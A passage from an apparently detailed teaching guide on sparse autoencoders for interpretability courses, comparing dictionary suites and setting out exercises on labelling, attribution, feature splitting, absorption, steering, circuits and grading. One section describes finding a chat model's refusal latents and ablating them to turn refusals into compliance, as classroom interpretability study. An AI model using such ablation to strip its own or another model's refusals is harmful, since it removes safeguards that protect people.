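The choice of denominator can change variance explained by many points. Suppose the average activation accounts for a share $m$ of the mean squared length. The formula that He and colleagues use, $\text{EV}_{\text{length}}$, gives credit for this share, and the one that Lieberum and colleagues use, $\text{EV}_{\text{mean}}$, does not. If both use the same averages over tokens, the conversion is

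$$\text{EV}_{\text{mean}} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{EV}_{\text{length}}}{1 - m}.$$

A Llama Scope score of 70% becomes 62.5% with $m = 0.2$ and 40% with $m = 0.5$. Because $m$ differs between models and layers, no fixed correction works for a whole suite, but anyone with the activations can compute $m$ in one line of code.

Bloom's original code also failed to subtract the average activation when computing the variance. After the commenter pointed this out, Bloom recalculated the figures for the same layers with the subtraction and got very similar results. Implementations may differ in other ways, such as whether they divide token by token or only after adding up all the errors. A gap of a few points in variance explained therefore doesn't by itself indicate a mistake.

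Delta loss has no denominator, but it depends on the text and the tokenizer. Lieberum and colleagues found that it differed greatly between kinds of text, even with the same dictionaries. The tokenizer matters because the loss is averaged per token, and a token can cover more text in one model than in another. If GPT-2 small splits a 4,000-character passage into 1,000 tokens and Gemma 2 splits it into 900, delta losses of 0.15 and 0.11 per token correspond to 0.038 and 0.025 per character.

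Even per character, the figures can't be used to rank the dictionaries, because a dictionary for a more capable model has more to reconstruct and layer 8 of 12 isn't at the same relative depth as layer 12 of 26. The most useful comparison is between dictionaries for the same model and site, on the same passages and with the same code. The teacher can make this comparison by rerunning the reproduction test with only `sae_id` changed.

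## Which exercises each suite can support

Most of the teaching material that names its dictionaries uses Bloom's set for GPT-2 small or the 2024 Gemma Scope set for Gemma 2 2B. Gemma Scope 2 could replace them in several exercises, but a teacher would have to write much of the material.

### What existing courses assign

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), which trains people for technical AI safety work, has the most detailed exercises. In October 2024 they were one long set. Students loaded dictionaries with SAELens, rebuilt the parts of a feature dashboard, and searched attention dictionaries for latents involved in *indirect object identification*. In this task, a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Later parts covered transcoders and training.

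*New ARENA material*, an announcement from early 2026, divides the exercises into two sections. Section 1.3.3 covers individual SAEs. Section 1.4.2 covers transcoders, gradients between latents, and attribution graphs, which students build first from scratch and then with the `circuit-tracer` library. Each section takes one to two days.

When Gemma Scope 2 came out in December 2025, its developers planned to move the ARENA exercises to it. They had probably not done so by mid-2026. The announcement doesn't mention the move, and an unofficial study guide, arena-in-12-weeks' *SAEs on real models*, still says that the notebook's Gemma sections use the original Gemma Scope. The guide's sample code loads Bloom's layer 7 dictionary. This evidence is weak because the guide may be out of date, so a teacher should search the current notebook for `from_pretrained` before reserving GPUs.

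University syllabuses rarely name a suite:

- Northeastern University's *Week 2* (spring 2026) sends students to Neuronpedia to look for latents related to humour, then has them steer with one.
- Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* bases 75% of the grade on reimplementing a key figure from a published paper.
- Saarland University's *Software Project* (2025) gives SAEs one week, with a short lecture, a hands-on part and a small homework.
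- At the University of Amsterdam, Carcassi, in *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models*, has groups apply SAEs and other methods to one small model of, for example, mazes. Because the model's world is simple and well defined, the class has some idea in advance of what its weights may contain.

Student projects that use Gemma Scope include Bau Lab's *Machine Unlearning Using Sparse Autoencoders* and *Easily Evaluate SAE-Steered Models with EleutherAI*, which was done for an AI alignment course. Two ready-made resources suit a first session. *Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) from Gemma Scope* (Wu, 2024) provides a notebook on interpreting and steering Gemma 2 2B. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains SAEs on a web page with a map of latents.

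No published study seems to measure what students learn from SAE exercises, or whether they learn more with one suite than another. Northeastern University (2026) invited its students to join a study of the course's learning outcomes, which may eventually give some evidence. Until then, the choice of exercises depends on what the dictionaries can do and on teachers' experience.

### Testing a dashboard label on new text

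In one exercise, students read a latent's dashboard, write a one-sentence label, and test it on sentences they make up. This exercise needs only a dictionary with live inference, so almost every suite supports it. In arena-in-12-weeks, students prepare by finding one latent that looks semantic, one that looks syntactic and one they can't explain. The unexplained latent is worth keeping in the assignment, because otherwise everyone brings an easy case.

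Each student writes ten sentences that should activate the latent and ten near misses that shouldn't. If the label is "names of months", the near misses might include "may" as a verb, weekdays and seasons. Students write down their predictions before running anything. Ten sentences are enough to refute a label but not to establish it, because a latent that fires on none of the ten near misses could still fire on up to about a quarter of such sentences ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$).

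Labels go wrong mostly because dashboards show the strongest activations. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* proposes a student project to search for misleading dashboards, and cites Berkson's paradox as one inspiration. Suppose a latent responds to medical words and, independently, to words in lists. A text appears on the dashboard if it has enough of either property, so the top examples can make the two look like alternatives even though they are unrelated in ordinary text. Sampling examples from the whole range of activations corrects this.

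Northeastern gives students 20 minutes to find latents and 15 to analyse one, and they also look for similar latents in earlier and later layers. An hour is more realistic if students also have to write new sentences. Students using Bloom's ReLU dictionaries also need the agreed cut-off for weak activations.

### Attributing a prediction to latents

Students can also ask which latents made the model prefer one next token to another. They first choose a number $m$ to explain. In the Mary and John sentence, this is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". An SAE splits the activation into a bias, the latents' contributions and an error $\mathbf{e}$, so its first-order effect on $m$ splits in the same way:

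$$\nabla m \cdot \mathbf{x} = \nabla m \cdot \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\nabla m \cdot \mathbf{d}_i + \nabla m \cdot \mathbf{e}.$$

Each term of the sum is one latent's attribution. One forward and one backward pass compute all the attributions, which takes seconds on a laptop with GPT-2 small. Students then remove the 20 latents with the largest attributions, one at a time, and compare the actual change in $m$ with the estimate. The actual and estimated changes should agree in sign for most large attributions. They will differ where the rest of the network responds non-linearly, for example when an attention head starts attending to another word.

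Students should add up attributions over every position, because a later attention head can copy "Mary" from where the name first appears. If they look only at the last token, they may conclude that no latent represents the name. They should also report the error term's attribution. If it is larger than any single latent's, the dictionary has left out much of what matters for this prediction.

GPT-2 small works well here because it can do the task. For questions of fact, Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B is safer, and the teacher should first check that the model gives the right answer. With plain TopK dictionaries, such as OpenAI's and Qwen-Scope's, students should remove a latent by setting it to zero after the encoder has run. If they change the pre-activations instead, another latent takes its place in the top k.

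### Following a concept across layers

A residual-stream dictionary for every layer lets a class see where a concept first appears and where it fades. Students can pick a latent in a middle layer, run the same 100,000 tokens through every dictionary, and find the latent in each layer whose values correlate best with the original's. The GPT-2 post also suggests a larger version of this task, which is to find redundant latents in neighbouring layers.

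Students then plot the highest correlation found in each layer. A latent for a concept that depends on context should match poorly in the first layers and better near the chosen layer, while a latent for a single word may match well from the start. The search always returns a best match, even among unrelated latents, so the plot needs a baseline. Students can get one by repeating the search with the original latent's values shuffled between tokens, which shows how high a correlation can arise by chance.

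Comparing decoder directions is a quicker but less reliable way to match latents across layers than the correlation method. A later layer can represent the same concept in a different direction, so low similarity doesn't mean the concept is gone. With GPT-2 small, the correlation method takes an estimated six minutes on a laptop, mostly for encoding.

Llama Scope is the simplest suite for this exercise because its dictionaries are set up the same way at every layer. Qwen-Scope is similarly uniform. With the 2024 Gemma Scope suite, students have to match L0 across layers first, or a jump in the plot may come from the dictionary instead of the model. With Gemma Scope 2, they have to use an L0 of about 10 or 100 at every layer.

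### Feature splitting on three releases

This exercise asks what becomes of one latent when the dictionary gets wider. Students choose a *parent* latent in a narrow dictionary and look for its *children*, the latents in a wider dictionary that cover the same text. Two shares describe each candidate:

- *Containment* is the share of the candidate's active tokens on which the parent is active too.
- *Coverage* is the share of the parent's active tokens on which the candidate is active.

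Suppose the parent fires on 400 tokens, a candidate fires on 160, and both fire on 152 of the same tokens. Containment is 152/160, or 0.95, and coverage is 152/400, or 0.38, so the candidate looks like a special case of the parent. If both shares are near 1, the candidate is the same feature as the parent, found again in the wider dictionary. Low containment means that the candidate fires mostly on tokens where the parent does not, even though their directions are similar.

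This code computes both shares for the 50 latents with the most similar directions. `x` holds the activations, one row per token, without start tokens.

```python
import torch

@torch.no_grad()
def active(sae, x, idx):
    return torch.cat([sae.encode(b)[:, idx] > 0 for b in x.split(512)])

@torch.no_grad()
def children(narrow, wide, parent, x, k=50):
    best = (wide.W_dec @ narrow.W_dec[parent]).topk(k)
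    p = active(narrow, x, [parent])
    c = active(wide, x, best.indices)
    both = (c & p).sum(0)
    return best, both / c.sum(0), both / p.sum()
```

The dot product equals the cosine similarity if every decoder direction has length 1, which is worth checking after loading. A candidate that never fires on the text has a containment of `nan`.

How similar do two directions have to be before they count as related? He and colleagues use a bound for random directions. If a dictionary had $M$ random directions in $n$ dimensions, the chance that any pair had a similarity above

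$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{12 \ln M}{n}}$$

would be about $2/M$. For Llama Scope's two widths, $\epsilon$ is 0.174 and 0.186. The same formula gives 0.22 for a 16K dictionary on Gemma 2 2B and 0.40 for a dictionary of 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small. A similarity of 0.3 therefore clears the bound in the two larger models but not in GPT-2 small. The bound is conservative, since the random directions that He and colleagues drew stayed well below it. Containment and coverage are better evidence in any case.

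About half the text should be on the parent's subject, because a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 will fire only about ten times in 100,000 tokens of web text. The other half should be on anything else. Otherwise, a candidate that also fires on unrelated text would look more contained than it is.

| | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
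| Widths | 768 to 98,304, doubling each time | 16K to 524K, doubling each time | 32K and 128K |
| Tokens | 100,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Hardware | Laptop | 16 GB GPU | 24 GB GPU, or NDIF for the activations |
| Estimated computing time | 5 minutes | 5 minutes, plus downloads | Under a minute, plus downloads |
| Class time | 60 minutes | 90 minutes | Two hours |

*GPT-2 small.* In SAELens, the release is `gpt2-small-res-jb-feature-splitting`, and the width comes at the end of each identifier, as in `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre_3072`. The steps are:

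1. Write ten sentences that share a broad property with obvious subtypes, such as months, numbers or personal names, and ten without it.
2. Find a latent in the 3,072-wide dictionary that fires on most of the first group and on few of the second.
3. Run `children` for each wider dictionary and keep the candidates with a containment above 0.5.
4. Read 20 random activating texts for each surviving candidate and give it a label.

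In a dictionary of 6,144 latents, students will often find one candidate with high containment and high coverage. In wider dictionaries, they should see several candidates, each with high containment but coverage of perhaps 0.1 to 0.4. If the parent fires on month names, one child might fire on those in dates and another on those in the opening of a news report. Not every parent splits, so it helps if each pair of students tries three parents. The children also may not match the categories people would choose, and there probably won't be one latent for each of the twelve months.

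The six widths at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B show whether a parent splits and at what width. For each width, students start with the child that covers the most of the parent's active tokens, then keep adding the child that covers the most of the remaining tokens until they reach 90%. If they plot the number of children needed against width, it should stay near 1 while the parent survives and rise once it splits. If 50 candidates don't reach 90%, either the search has missed some children or the wider dictionary no longer represents part of the parent's text.

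The dictionaries should have similar L0 values, or the plot will mix the effects of width and sparsity. All six take 19 GB in 32-bit precision, and the widest accounts for 9.7 GB of that. Students should run the model once, save the layer 12 activations, delete the model from memory, and load the wide dictionaries one at a time. Stopping at a width of 131K reduces the download to about 4.5 GB and still leaves four points on the plot.

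*Llama 3.1 8B.* Students can use Llama Scope to test He and colleagues' claim that the wide dictionary's Brexit latent is a new feature and not a combination of old ones. Its closest match in the narrower dictionaries was the general latent for historical movements. The paper describes both latents in words, so the class first has to find them:

1. Collect 30 passages about Brexit and 90 comparison passages, divided between other British politics, other referendums and other historical movements.
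2. In L15R-32x, find a latent that fires in nearly all the Brexit passages and almost none of the others.
3. Compare its direction with every direction in L15R-8x and list the ten most similar latents.
4. On the tokens where the Brexit latent fires, record which narrow latents fire too.

If the general latent fires on most of these tokens, the Brexit latent is probably one of its children. If it doesn't fire but latents for Britain, the European Union and referendums fire together, the Brexit latent may stand for a frequent combination. He and colleagues reject this alternative, writing that the wide latents are not merely linear combinations of narrow ones. Strictly, they almost certainly are, because 32,768 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space can generally add up to any vector, so the claim is only interesting for combinations of a few latents active at the same time.

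The class can also measure how much of Brexit the narrow dictionary misses. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the Brexit latent's direction and $\mathbf{e}$ the narrow dictionary's reconstruction error. Students average $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{e}$ over the Brexit tokens ($B$) and over the comparison tokens ($C$), and compute

$$r = \frac{(\bar{\mathbf{e}}_B - \bar{\mathbf{e}}_C)\cdot\mathbf{d}}{(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_B - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_C)\cdot\mathbf{d}}.$$

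If $r$ is near 0, the narrow dictionary already reproduces whatever distinguishes Brexit along this direction, and if it is near 1, the dictionary misses that information. The result needs a control because these dictionaries leave about 30% of every activation unexplained. The Second World War is a good one, since several latents in the cluster that He and colleagues studied represent it. An $r$ of 0.7 for Brexit and 0.2 for the war would support the claim of a new feature, while 0.3 for both would weaken it.

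I expect a value in between, with the general latent supplying only part of the direction. The difference between "split" and "new" would then be a matter of degree, and the class will learn more from defending a number than from choosing one of the two labels.

### Absorption in the first-letter task

Feature absorption is easiest to show with spelling. David Chanin and others used first letters because everyone can check the answer. For example, a latent may fire on words that start with S but not on "short", because another latent represents that word.

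An example with two directions shows why training favours this. Suppose the activation on "short" is $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}$, where $\mathbf{s}$ stands for "starts with S", $\mathbf{w}$ stands for the word itself, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both latents to be active here. But if the word latent has the direction $(\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{w})/\sqrt{2}$ and a value of $\sqrt{2}$, the S latent can be off and the reconstruction is still perfect. L0 falls from 2 to 1, and the L1 norm falls from 2 to 1.41. An encoder row of $\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{w}$ turns the S latent off only for "short", because it gives 0 on that word and 1 on other words that start with S.

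The exercise takes about 90 minutes:

1. Make a list of 500 common words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, about 100 of them starting with S.
2. Put each into the same short prompt and save the activation on the word in an early layer.
3. Train a linear classifier on half the words to recognise an initial S, and check it on the other half.
4. Find the latent that best separates the S words from the rest, and list the S words on which it is silent.
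5. On each of these words, look for an active latent whose direction is similar to the classifier's, and remove it to see whether the model still spells the word correctly.

To identify absorption, students need a word starting with S that the classifier gets right, an S latent that doesn't fire on it, and another latent that carries the first-letter information. Without the classifier, they can't tell whether the feature was absorbed or the model didn't represent the spelling at all. They should also check the S latent's pre-activation. If it is just below a JumpReLU threshold, the feature may be weakly present rather than absorbed.

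Gemma 2 2B with a 16K dictionary is the best choice for the absorption exercise. GPT-2 small spells poorly, so the last step often fails for reasons unrelated to the dictionary. Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, so students should find less absorption. If the latent for words starting with S is in the first group of latents, failing to fire on "short" increases the reconstruction error, because that group is also trained to reconstruct the word's activation on its own.

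For a comparison on the same model, a class can use the Gemma 2 2B set from *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, which SAELens loads as `gemma-2-2b-res-snap-matryoshka-dc`. In its developers' toy models, absorption and hedging have opposite effects on the encoder. A class that finds less absorption in this set should check whether the S latent also fires on words that don't start with S but tend to occur with words that do.

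### Steering

Most steering failures come from the choice of $\alpha$, the multiple of the latent's direction that students add to the activations. Students at Northeastern University try 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, as well as −1 to suppress the concept. The course project *Easily Evaluate SAE-Steered Models with EleutherAI* uses a coefficient of 240 with latent 12082, a "dogs" latent in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B whose highest recorded activation is 125.39. For a direction of length 1, a coefficient of 5 would be 4% of that maximum and would probably have no visible effect. Small coefficients can still be right, because a notebook may multiply $\alpha$ by the latent's maximum or by the length of the activation. Students need to know which scale their notebook uses before they interpret the results.

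A safe procedure is to set the steering strength as a multiple of the latent's maximum activation and try 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Five prompts at five strengths give 25 texts, which take a few minutes to generate on a GPU. Two students who don't know the settings then independently rate each text for how strongly the concept appears and how fluent it is. As the strength increases, the concept score should rise before fluency falls. If fluency falls first, the latent is a poor choice for steering or the layer is wrong.

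The steering exercise also needs a baseline to compare the latent with. Northeastern's project assignment has students write 10 to 20 pairs of prompts with and without their concept, subtract the mean activations, and steer with the difference. Students then steer with three to five SAE latents and judge which method works better. Scaling every vector to the same length makes the comparison fairer, and a random latent is a useful control. Prompting the model for the concept is the hardest baseline to beat.

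Published results disagree on whether SAEs steer models better than simple baselines. According to *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), SAEs steered poorly on the AxBench benchmark compared with a set of simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen present their own paper as a partial rebuttal and report that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Whether the SAE beats the baseline is therefore a poor basis for grading students.

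Gemma 2 2B and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models suit the steering exercise best, because their unsteered text is good enough for students to notice when steering damages it. GPT-2 small is usable if the concept is obvious and students compare many samples. In ARENA's material on misaligned models, students get a steering experiment that fails and have to find out why. A teacher could do the same here by giving students a steering coefficient on the wrong scale.

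### Tracing circuits with transcoders and attribution graphs

The nodes of an *attribution graph* are active latents, input tokens and the output token, and each link shows how much one node directly contributes to another. To build one, students replace every MLP block with a transcoder and hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at the values they had on the original prompt. Between any two latents, the model is then linear. The contribution of latent $s$ to a later latent $t$ is

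$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\,\big(\mathbf{w}_t \cdot \mathbf{J}\,\mathbf{d}_s\big),$$

where $\mathbf{d}_s$ is the direction that $s$ writes, $\mathbf{w}_t$ is the encoder row of $t$, and the matrix $\mathbf{J}$ describes how the frozen attention blocks and residual connections carry a vector from one to the other.

Students can check their code by adding up the contributions to $t$ from all latents, token embeddings, biases and transcoder errors. The total must equal the pre-activation of $t$, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, the code has missed a path or frozen the wrong quantity. Most links are tiny, so students then *prune* the graph, keeping only the nodes and links that matter for the output.

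A common prompt for the exercise is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The teacher first confirms that the model answers "Austin". Students then look in the graph for latents related to Texas between those for Dallas and the answer. If they find any, they can remove them and check whether "Austin" becomes less likely, or replace them with latents for another state and check whether the model gives that state's capital. Without this intervention, the graph is a hypothesis about the replacement model, and the real model could compute the answer differently.

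All of a model's transcoders have to be in memory at once, which raises the hardware requirements. In 16-bit precision, the 26 transcoders for Gemma 2 2B add about 4 GB to the model's 5.2 GB. The 32 narrower transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B add 17 GB to the model's 16 GB, which is too much for a 24 GB card. Gemma 3 1B with 16K transcoders needs about 4 GB in total, plus working memory for backward passes.

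An existing tool is the better choice for a single two-hour session, because building graphs from scratch, as in ARENA's section 1.4.2, takes at least a day. Neuronpedia's January 2026 newsletter lists support for any transformer model among the updates to Circuit Tracer, but this kind of graph still requires transcoders for the model. With GPT-2 small, the Mary and John sentence is a better prompt than a factual question, but completing it depends heavily on attention, and the graph holds attention patterns fixed without explaining them. Llama Scope 2 for Qwen3-1.7B is the release to use for studying why a head attended to a particular word.

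### Studying refusal

To study why a chat model refuses a request, a class needs an instruction-tuned model and, preferably, sparse autoencoders trained on its conversations. Gemma Scope 2 is the only suite that offers both at sizes from 270 million parameters up, and Google lists the study of refusal among its intended uses. Students can explore McDougall and colleagues' demo of safety-relevant latents before writing any code.

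To look for refusal latents, students write 20 pairs of requests, each with one the model declines and a similar one it answers. The answered request might be "How do I kill a Python process?", which sounds violent but is harmless. Students then compare latents on the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins. A latent involved in refusing should fire mainly on the request the model declines, while a latent for violence may fire on both. The comparison helps students avoid the usual mistake of labelling latents for dangerous subjects as refusal latents.

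They then remove the best candidate and count how many of the 20 declined requests get a different response. They repeat the test with a random latent of similar strength. If six responses change and all six go from refusal to compliance, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time ($2 \times 0.5^6$). Fewer than six changes would be weak evidence.

Students can avoid harmful text by using mild requests that the model still declines and stopping generation after ten tokens, which is enough to tell "I can't help" from "Sure". They should check a small model's behaviour first, because the 270M model may answer some requests it should decline and misunderstand others.

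The alternatives are weaker. The 2024 Gemma suite covers only three layers of an instruction-tuned model, Llama Scope's dictionaries were trained on the base model and may lack the relevant latents, and Goodfire removed some of those latents before release.

### Training a dictionary and comparing it with a released one

GPT-2 small is the only sensible model for a course exercise in training a sparse autoencoder, because a run takes little compute and Bloom's settings and training text are both public. Gemma Scope's training text is proprietary, according to He and colleagues, so students could match its settings but not its data. Llama Scope used a public text collection, but collecting activations from an 8B model takes a lot of compute.

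Students start the training run before class and spend the session comparing their latents with the released ones. For each of their latents, they find the released latent with the most similar direction, then plot the distribution of these similarities. He et al. made the same plot for their TopK and ReLU dictionaries at layer 15, with a pair of random dictionaries as the baseline. The similarities were well above the baseline, so they concluded that the two kinds of dictionary learn similar latents.

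A student's plot should also be far to the right of the random one, but with a tail of latents that have no counterpart. One run may have learned a latent for a rare concept when the other did not, so the student should read a sample from the tail before deciding whether these latents are mistakes. If the student's dictionary is narrower than the released one, many released latents will have no match however good the training was.

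A class without a GPU can compare the extra autoencoders in Gemma Scope 2 that differ only in random seed. Students can practise training autoencoders with less compute in ARENA's older training exercises, because some of the models there have only one or two layers.

### Comparing activation functions

Comparing Bloom's ReLU, OpenAI's TopK and Google's JumpReLU dictionaries side by side can't isolate the effect of the activation function, because Google's uses a different model from the other two and all three differ in width, training text and L0. If the Gemma latents look cleaner, the cause may be one of these other differences rather than JumpReLU.

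Bloom's layer 8 dictionary and OpenAI's dictionary for the end of layer 7 allow a fairer comparison, because both decompose the same vector in GPT-2 small and the narrower OpenAI version has a similar width to Bloom's. They still differ in L0, passage length and training method, so students can use the pair to see how weak activations look under each function, but not to decide which function is better.

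A proper comparison needs SAEs that one group trained for the purpose. SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) includes over 200, covering several architectures and training methods at matched widths and a range of sparsity levels, for Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 160M. It scores each SAE on eight measures, including interpretability, how well it separates concepts, and usefulness for removing knowledge from a model. Its main finding is that better reconstruction at a given sparsity doesn't reliably make an SAE more useful. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly worse than the others but separated concepts much better.

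For *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs with five architectures on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 3B. The title's question makes a good class project at a smaller scale. Each group takes one dictionary, rates 20 random latents for interpretability and steers with five of them. The class then checks whether ranking the dictionaries by interpretability gives the same order as ranking them by steering.

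To compare activation functions, students choose SAEBench dictionaries of one width, measure L0 on their own text, and keep those whose L0 values are within about 10% of each other. They then compare delta loss, scores from the label test, and the share of activations below a tenth of each latent's maximum, which should be highest for ReLU. Loss recovered is less helpful here because it changes little between dictionaries. Neuronpedia lists a score of 0.99 for the 16K Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 12, and a dictionary that raised the loss twice as much would still score 0.98.

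### Exercises against suites

The GPT-2 small column includes Bloom's, OpenAI's and the other sets for that model.

| Exercise | GPT-2 small | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Llama Scope | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a label | Yes, with a cut-off for ReLU | Yes, with the most existing material | Yes, if live inference works | Yes | Yes |
| Attributing a prediction | Yes, for simple tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, removing latents after the ranking |
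| Following a concept across layers | Yes, but no context in Bloom's layer 0 | Yes, after matching L0 | Yes, at an L0 of about 10 or 100 | Best | Yes |
| Feature splitting | Yes, at layer 8 | Best, at layer 12 | Matryoshka training interferes | Two widths only | No |
| Absorption | Weak speller | Best | Probably little to find | Possible | Possible |
| Steering | Hard to judge | Yes | Best for chat models | Yes | Yes, mostly base models |
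| Circuits | Yes, with separate transcoders | 2B only | Best | Needs over 33 GB | No; use Llama Scope 2 |
| Refusal | No | 9B, three layers | Best | May lack the relevant latents | 27B only |
| Training and comparing | Best | Training text not public | Ready-made copies with different seeds | Expensive | Expensive |
| Comparing activation functions | Rough comparison | Use SAEBench's set for Gemma 2 2B | No | No | No |

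## What tests of these dictionaries mean for grading

Many of these exercises end with a claim such as "Gemma 2 uses this latent to represent court rulings". For this to be true, the label must fit, the model must use the latent, and the latent must be more than an accident of one training run. Since early 2025, researchers have tested such claims on the open suites or on the same models, and most of their results justify more caution than a typical lab report shows.

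### A latent belongs to one dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find a unique and complete set of units that don't break down into simpler ones. They used eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with the same widths as Bloom's graded set, and two Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by inserting latents from a wider dictionary into a narrower one, which they call *stitching*. If the narrow dictionary already covers what the new latent represents, the reconstruction gets worse because it now contains the same thing twice. If the reconstruction improves, the narrow dictionary was missing something. For example, the 1,536-latent dictionary has a latent for "make sure", and the closest directions in the 768-latent dictionary have a cosine similarity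 of only about 0.3. On text where this latent fires, the narrow dictionary's squared error is 3.3, compared with 2.7 elsewhere, while the wider dictionary's is 2.5, compared with 2.2. In total, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close match. So a student who searches a dictionary for a concept and finds nothing can't conclude that the model lacks it.

Wide dictionaries have the opposite problem, because one latent can combine several simpler concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second, small SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents, to rebuild each direction from about four simpler ones. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.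 However, the small SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

Leask and colleagues still think SAEs can be useful, and advise trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task. Students using different dictionaries may therefore hand in different labels for the same text, such as "scientists" and "Einstein", and each can be right about their own dictionary. A claim about "this latent in this dictionary" deserves more credit than one about "the model's Einstein feature".

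Even at a fixed width, another training run gives different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. For an MLP in Pythia 160M, 42% of 32,768 latents were shared, and for one in Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 were. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in none of the others.

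These figures are for TopK SAEs. ReLU SAEs agreed more, and earlier studies of GPT-2 found over 90% of latents shared between ReLU dictionaries, though those dictionaries were also narrower. The input's scale also affects how well SAEs recover features. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) raised the average similarity between learned and true features from 0.51 to 0.91 by rescaling synthetic data, without removing any information. The same kind of rescaling made recovery worse on data generated differently.

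A latent without a counterpart in another run can still have a good label. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents fires on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description scored 0.865 in their test, but its similarity to its partner in the other run was only 0.10. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that latents which reappear across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns, but groups of them span a space that reappears across runs. This is possible because three perpendicular directions from one run and three from another can span the same three-dimensional space even if no direction from the first run has a similarity above 0.67 with any from the second.

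Under the marking rule, students repeat the label test on a second dictionary and get marks for doing and interpreting the check rather than for finding a match. If 30% of latents are shared, about 21 students in a class of 30 would find no match through no fault of their own. The real number should be lower because students tend to choose clear latents that fire fairly often.

### Good labels for partly random SAEs

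In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well an SAE scores when part of it is prevented from learning freely. They trained their own SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three restricted versions. In the *frozen decoder* version, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values. In the *frozen encoder* version, the encoder directions stay at theirs, so chance largely determines which texts activate each latent. In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

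The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent. The editing test swaps latents to make the model output, for example, that Paris is in Japan, and checks that it still gives French as the language spoken there.

| | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
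| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The interpretability test was a sorting test like the one for Gemma Scope 2, with descriptions based on each latent's strongest texts. The latent fired, at various strengths, on 50 of the 100 texts to be sorted. The trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, but some of those had sensible labels, such as words for kindness and other good qualities in people.

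The paper's main claim, that the baselines match trained SAEs, is a little too strong. It rests on comparing the trained SAE with the best baseline on each measure, but no single baseline matches it on all of them. The differences were statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of variance explained and in 41 of the 60 for probing and editing. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

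Their synthetic test is harder to dismiss. They generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with realistic differences in how often each feature occurs. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%, almost all of them frequent ones. TopK did not keep this advantage on real activations, where its frozen versions were about as close to the trained SAE as the other types' frozen versions were.

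A convincing label is weak evidence by itself, and students need to know how often a random direction would get an equally convincing one. They can draw 19 random directions, set each one's threshold so that it fires on as many tokens as the latent does, and score these directions and the latent on the same task. If the latent is no better than a random direction, it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest. A teacher can also hide a random direction among the latents students label, and should give full marks to anyone who reports that it has no clear meaning.

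### Latents against simple probes

A *linear probe* is a classifier trained directly on the model's activations, using examples that people have labelled. When a student claims that a latent detects something, a linear probe is the natural baseline for comparison. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared latents with linear probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. The paper used Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests with Llama Scope.

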